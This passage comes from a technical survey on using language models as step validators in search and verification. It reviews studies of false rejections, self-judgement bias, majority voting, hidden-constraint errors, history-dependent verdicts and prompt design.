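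In one variation, Barkallah and colleagues treated every objection from stage 2 as valid. The results were worse than those of a direct question, so a search should not end a branch on a first, unreviewed objection. In another variation, they skipped the rewriting and asked about one original step at a time, while showing the model the whole solution. The model then flagged fewer steps but was right more often, and it needed six runs to find as many errors as one direct question. This setup is close to how a search uses a validator, and the result suggests that asking step by step makes this model more cautious about rejecting.

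The rule in stage 4 suits a referee, who would rather read a needless objection than miss an error. A search program could instead reject a step only if every run flags an error in it.

### Unsupported claims in factual questions

Factual questions can also take several steps. To find the birthplace of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director, then the birthplace. A step fails here if the documents retrieved so far do not support it, even if it is true.

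Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, built GraphRail, a checker for such questions. A language model extracts facts from the question, the documents and the agent's reasoning, in the form "film – directed by – person". A program then compares these facts by fixed rules and reports an error if a claim lacks support or contradicts a document, or if the agent never found the evidence it needed.

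People labelled 500 runs of an agent called Search-R1 on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, and found 45.2% of the runs error-free. GraphRail detected 96.0% of the faulty runs, while GPT-4.1-mini, which gave only a verdict, detected 56.2%. But only 58.1% of the runs GraphRail flagged were faulty, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures imply that GraphRail flagged about 84% of the error-free runs and GPT-4.1-mini about 14%.

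GraphRail's comparison gives the same result each time, but it can still mistake a supported claim for an unsupported one, which makes it risky to prune with. Its rules need a close match among facts that a language model has extracted, so the match can fail if the model leaves out a fact or phrases it differently.

The same checker did better as a source of advice. When Jeon and colleagues passed its findings to Search-R1 during the run, the share of exactly correct answers on a second set of questions, 2WikiMultihopQA, rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. But another agent, ReAct, fell from 42.0% to about 40% on HotpotQA.

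*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) also used verdicts to prompt revision. A trained verifier compared each step with the supplied passages, and the model that wrote a rejected step could retry it up to three times. Average accuracy over five models and three sets of questions rose from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, it fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. As in the simulated household tasks, a wrong rejection leads only to another attempt.

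On factual questions, pruning every unsupported step would also stop many runs that lead to the right answer. People found at least one error in 55% of the runs in which Search-R1 answered a 2WikiMultihopQA question correctly. A perfect validator would have stopped all of those runs, and the agent would have had to find a supported route instead. That is worthwhile only if the user needs to trust the reasoning.

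### From benchmark scores to pruning

The share of correct steps that a model rejects can overstate how often a search would prune a correct solution. GPT-5 rejected nearly 6% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. If those errors were independent, it would accept about 59% of correct proofs with nine steps, roughly the average length. In fact, it accepted 36 of the 42 correct proofs, or 86%.

The strict labelling rule probably explains much of the gap. Once the model has wrongly rejected a step, it must also reject every later step that builds on it, so one mistake counts several times. Only the first rejection affects a search. Accepting 86% of correct nine-step proofs corresponds to a false-rejection rate of about 1.7% per step. At that rate, a correct path with 20 verdicts survives 71% of the time. Because the sample has only 42 correct proofs, the true share of correct proofs that GPT-5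 rejects could plausibly be from 5% to 29%.

Llama-3.3-70B rejected only one of the 42, but it also accepted 84% of the faulty proofs, so a search that used it would prune very little. On these proofs, none of the six models in the table both accepted nearly all the good work and rejected most of the faulty steps.

Like the planning tests, these benchmarks use finished solutions. A validator in a search can't use later steps to interpret earlier ones, and a gap that the next step would fill may look like an error.

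The labels also record whether a step is correct, not whether it can lead to a solution. A validator could therefore score perfectly on these benchmarks and still approve partial solutions that can't be completed. To measure this error, researchers would need to test whether a strong solver can complete the solution from the correct steps before each labelled mistake.

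## Whether models judge their own work less well, and how the question changes the answer

Many published error rates come from models judging other models' solutions. In a search, the same model often proposes a step and then judges it. This *self-judgement* avoids running a second model, but a model that misread a rule when proposing a step may misread it again when checking the step. The verdict can also depend on the prompt, such as whether it covers all the rules at once and how much of the earlier search it includes.

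### Pairing solvers with verifiers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A solver model answered each problem, and a verifier model reasoned in writing before judging the answer correct or incorrect. The nine tasks included small 3-SAT problems, Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, mathematics and factual questions. Each verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

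Their measure, *verifier gain*, assumes that a program keeps asking the solver until the verifier accepts an answer. Let s be the share of the solver's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the accepted answer is correct with probability

P = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f),

and the gain is P − s. For a solver that is right 60% of the time, three invented verifiers would compare as follows:

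| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | P | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 88% | 28 points |
| 95% | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 10% | 1% | 94% | 34 points |

The third verifier has the highest gain although it rejects nine correct answers in ten. These rejections do little harm if the solver can try again, but they would ruin a search that prunes permanently. Gain shows how well acceptance separates right from wrong answers, but it is a poor measure of false prunes.

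Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models in other families. The better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted wrong answers from itself and its own family. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the verifier's solutions were to the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted.

One possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

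The difficulty of detecting the errors may also explain part of the result. A strong model makes few mistakes on easy problems, so its own wrong answers are mostly subtle. When it judges answers from other model families, those answers include the blunders of much weaker models, which are easier to catch.

### Liking an answer and repeating an error

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by giving every verifier the same wrong answers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how believable each model's errors are.

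All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a verifier accepted 60% of other models' errors, it would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

A model might do this because it is biased toward its own answers, right or wrong, or because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the error. A general bias would raise its acceptance of its correct and incorrect answers equally. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

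| Verifier | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Average | 17.6 | 10.5 |

Models' general liking for their own work can account for about 10.5 points. The other 7.1 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to errors, but they depend heavily on Gemma-4. Without it, the average difference would be 3.3 points.

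A model that generally favours its own work acts in a search as if its threshold for accepting steps were lower. It wrongly rejects fewer of its own good steps and lets more bad ones through. If it instead repeats an error when judging a step that it made when writing it, the only effect is more false passes. Both effects are fairly harmless where false passes do little damage, as in the 3-SAT experiment with a corrupted oracle, but they are dangerous if the same model also approves the finished answer. Models are not always lenient with their own work, though. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected most of the correct ones.

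Results on medical images are weak evidence about search. The answers were short and complete, so no verifier had to follow a chain of steps or decide whether an unfinished solution could still succeed. Many errors probably came from missing something in the picture, which the same model is likely to miss again, whereas a model that checks arithmetic can redo the sum. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The experiments show that a model can repeat its errors when it checks its own work, but the effect may be much smaller in planning or mathematics.

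### Why more votes may not help

A program can ask for several verdicts and take the majority. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two verdicts are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three verdicts are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all three share the same error, the rate stays at 10%. The real rate is probably somewhere in between. For example, suppose a model always misjudges 8% of states because it has misunderstood a rule, and makes random errors on about 2% of the rest. A majority vote would remove most of the random errors but leave the 8% unchanged.

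| Votes | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 10% |

Taking more votes removes the random errors but leaves the 8%, and it raises the error rate on some states. If a model misjudges a particular state 70% of the time, a majority of three votes misjudges it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%.

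In the medical experiments, Jin and colleagues had models retry questions they had answered wrongly, without showing them their first answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and about 8% of the new answers were correct. Some of this repetition occurs because a second wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has to match the first. But the new answers were correct less often on open questions (7%) than on yes-or-no questions (14%).

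Even after models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, ended up wrong but accepted as correct.

Voting may still reduce false prunes. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, voting made Qwen3-8B reject fewer correct proofs but hardly helped it find more errors. This would be expected if the model's wrong rejections vary between attempts while it misses the same errors each time.

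The results on similarity suggest taking votes from dissimilar models. But Lu and colleagues tested verifiers one at a time, so they did not measure how much a mixed panel would help.

### Checking only the most obvious constraint

Errors can also repeat because the model checks the same part of the problem every time. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) suspected that models check the most conspicuous, or *salient*, constraint and accept a claim if that one holds. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because they usually make a claim false by changing one conspicuous detail, such as a number, and a model that checks only that detail still gives the right verdict.

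They therefore built false claims whose conspicuous parts were true, using clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts:

1. GPT-5-mini took a true claim and wrote down five separate facts from the evidence behind it.
2. It combined the facts into three relationships, and the relationships into three conclusions.
3. It altered one relationship or conclusion, for instance by extending a finding about one group of patients to everyone, and rewrote the claim to match.
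4. People removed ambiguous claims and claims that were true after all, which left about 200 for each kind of evidence.

The table averages the results for four of the eight commercial models over the three kinds of evidence.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Claims with a conspicuous error rejected | Claims with a hidden error rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 93% | 86% |
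| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83% | 88% | 70% |

All eight models did worse on the hidden errors with every kind of evidence, by 2 to 27 percentage points. With about 200 claims per test, the smallest drops could be due to chance, but chance can't explain a drop in all 24 comparisons. The two models that caught the most hidden errors here also rejected the most valid claims.

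The models may have checked the hidden constraint and got it wrong rather than skipped it, since it required combining several facts. Liu and colleagues found that giving the models the separate facts did not consistently improve accuracy, but also giving them the relationships between the facts did. The models' written reasoning was also somewhat more thorough on claims with hidden errors than on ordinary ones, which does not suggest that they usually stopped at the first constraint.

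Changing the prompt shifted the balance between accepting claims with errors and rejecting valid ones. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, or to accept it unless the evidence contradicted it. In some runs, the model first had to list the parts of the claim. The strictest combination, listing the parts and requiring support for each, caught more hidden errors than the original prompt but also rejected more valid claims. It still missed more hidden errors than conspicuous ones. Under the other rule, listing the parts made the model more lenient.

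A strict prompt also helped a model find its own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, checked its answers to competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and a rejection counted only if the model identified the actual mistake. Requiring support for every part of an answer raised its combined score from 0.29 to 0.35 in mathematics and from 0.22 to 0.26 in science, so it still missed or misidentified most of its errors.

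### One question per constraint

In those experiments, the model listed the parts and judged them in a single reply. A program can instead ask about each constraint separately. Suppose it is building a conference timetable and has reached this state:

| Time | Room | Speaker | Expected audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Hall, 80 seats | Ito | 60 |
| 10–11 | Studio, 30 seats | Okafor | 25 |
| 11–12 | Hall, 80 seats | Ito | 70 |
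| 14–15 | Studio, 30 seats | Ito | 20 |

In a timetable of talks, every audience must fit its room, no room may hold two talks at once, and nobody may speak for more than two hours in total. Suppose a partial timetable follows the first two rules but has Ito speaking for three hours. If the question is "Is this a valid partial timetable?", a model may check the room sizes and look for double bookings, find no problem, and answer yes. Asking "Does anyone speak for more than two hours in total?" directs the model to add up each speaker's hours, a check it would otherwise have to identify itself.

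The program keeps the state only if all the answers are favourable, so every extra question is another chance to reject a valid state. If the errors are independent, the probabilities of a valid state passing each question multiply, as they do across the steps of a path.

A state that breaks one rule passes only if the model misses that violation and doesn't wrongly report another. The table compares one overall question with three separate questions, each with a 5% chance of a wrong rejection and a 10% chance of missing a violation. The figures are invented.

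| Way of asking | Valid states rejected | States with one violation accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 5% | 30% |
| Three separate questions | 14% | 9% |

Separate questions catch far more violations, but they lower the chance that a correct path survives 20 verdicts from 36% to 5%. To keep the rate of false prunes at 5% per verdict, each question could wrongly reject at most 1.7% of correct partial solutions.

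Shared errors have the opposite effect here to the one they have on a vote. If the model's single misreading of the timetable causes all three wrong rejections, the total stays at 5%.

A model asked one overall question still has to get every part right, so its accuracies on the parts multiply. Phua and colleagues trained small transformers to decide, from the record of a search, whether it had visited all k branches below a point in a tree. Accuracy fell roughly as rᵏ, where r is the accuracy of finding one branch in the record. At r = 99%, a model would be right 97% of the time with three branches and 53% of the time with 64. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the record listed the visited branches together in one place.

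Asking separate questions also lets the program answer some of them itself. It can add up Ito's hours and leave the model to judge only rules such as "neighbouring talks should suit the same audience". But asking about individual rules does not detect dead ends such as 10, 13 and 13 in the Game of 24.

### The same state after a different history

If a program keeps the whole search in one conversation, the model's input also includes earlier attempts, which can influence its verdict. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search can compute 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4, or do these steps in the opposite order. Both routes leave 4 and 6, so the verdict on what can follow should be the same.

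Phua and colleagues tested this with transformers of about 6 million parameters, trained on records of searches by a conventional solver. Each record contained the problem and every decision so far, and the model had to predict the next action, including when to backtrack. They then paired records that had reached identical states by different routes. The model's top action was the same for both records in only 71% of the 28,420 3-SAT pairs, and in 89% of the 458 graph-colouring pairs.

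Some of these differences were harmless, because two variables can be equally good choices for the next step. A second test therefore covered only the decision to continue or backtrack. With the history, the 3-SAT model gave a higher probability of backtracking to the state with a broken condition than to the state with none in 94% of comparisons. This fell to 77% without the history.

The remedy changes the model's *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier parts of a text. *Selective state attention* applies a fixed mask that hides earlier decisions:

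| While choosing an action, the model can read | Problem | Earlier decisions | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | yes | yes | yes |
| Selective state attention | yes | no | yes |

The numbering of positions in the text can also restart with each decision, so the length of the search doesn't affect the model either. Phua and colleagues prove that the output then depends only on the problem and the current state. In the experiment, the top action was the same for every pair.

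When the program supplied only the problem and the current state, the masked model solved 93.4% of the 3-SAT problems and the ordinary model solved 4.8%. An ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 individual states did about as well as the masked model, solving 93.0%.

Hiding the history from the model is safe only if the description of the state is complete and usable. When the description listed the remaining conditions instead of each variable's current status, the model without the history solved only 4.7% of problems. Similarly, if a planning rule depends on which block moved last, the state description must include that fact.

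A model's verdicts can be consistent but wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the masked model chose to backtrack in 9.2% of the states in which no condition had failed, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary model with its history. Some of those states may have been dead ends, in which case backtracking was correct.

Phua and colleagues suggest that clearing the context and writing out the current state before each decision could have the same effect in large pretrained models, but they did not test this. Large models learn from far more varied text than search records, so their verdicts may depend on history less, or differently. A developer could measure this dependence by showing a model the same states after different histories and counting how often the verdict changes.

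### Ways of asking for the verdict

Asking for an immediate yes or no takes the least compute but leaves no room for intermediate calculations, so it suits a question such as "Is the 9 still available?" better than one that requires a long sum. In Anjum's tests, the models that didn't write out their reasoning did no better than always giving the same answer.

Asking a model to reason before it judges usually helps, as it did for GPT-5.5 in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Lu and colleagues had all their verifiers reason first, because Song and colleagues had found this more stable than a multiple-choice format, but the verifiers still showed the bias towards similar solutions.

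A program can also read the probability a model gives to the word "True". Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their own proposed answers and used this probability as a measure of confidence. Large models were fairly well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that more recent judges are often overconfident.

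Even a badly calibrated probability can contain information that a yes-or-no answer loses. On graph colouring, the masked model of Phua and colleagues almost always assigned a higher probability of backtracking to states with an exposed conflict than to other states. But this probability exceeded 50% for only about 4% of the conflicts, so a yes-or-no answer would have missed nearly all of them. A lower threshold would have caught most of them with almost no false alarms.

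The program can also ask for a refutation. Jin and colleagues designed a procedure called MirageCheck for answers that a model has already accepted. Suppose the model has accepted "The abnormality is in the left lung":

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. Suppose it now says "the right lung".
2. From the two answers, it writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as "On which side is the abnormality?"
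3. It answers that question from the image, without seeing either answer.
4. It decides which answer the observation supports, without knowing which one it had accepted. If the observation does not support the accepted answer, the program withdraws the acceptance.

The second answer determines what to look for but does not count as a vote. The table shows averages over six models and five sets of questions. The last column gives rates derived from the published figures.

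| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 16% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% |

The procedure separated right from wrong answers better overall, but it rejected right answers more than twice as often. This is partly because it re-examines only accepted answers, so it can never reverse a rejection. A search in which false prunes do the most harm would instead need to re-examine each rejection before pruning, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

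An objection can be wrong, as Barkallah and colleagues found with unreviewed objections to proofs. In a formal problem, the program can prompt the model for an objection that the program can check. If the model rejects a step in the Game of 24 because "the 9 has already been used", the program can discard the objection if 9 is still among the remaining numbers.
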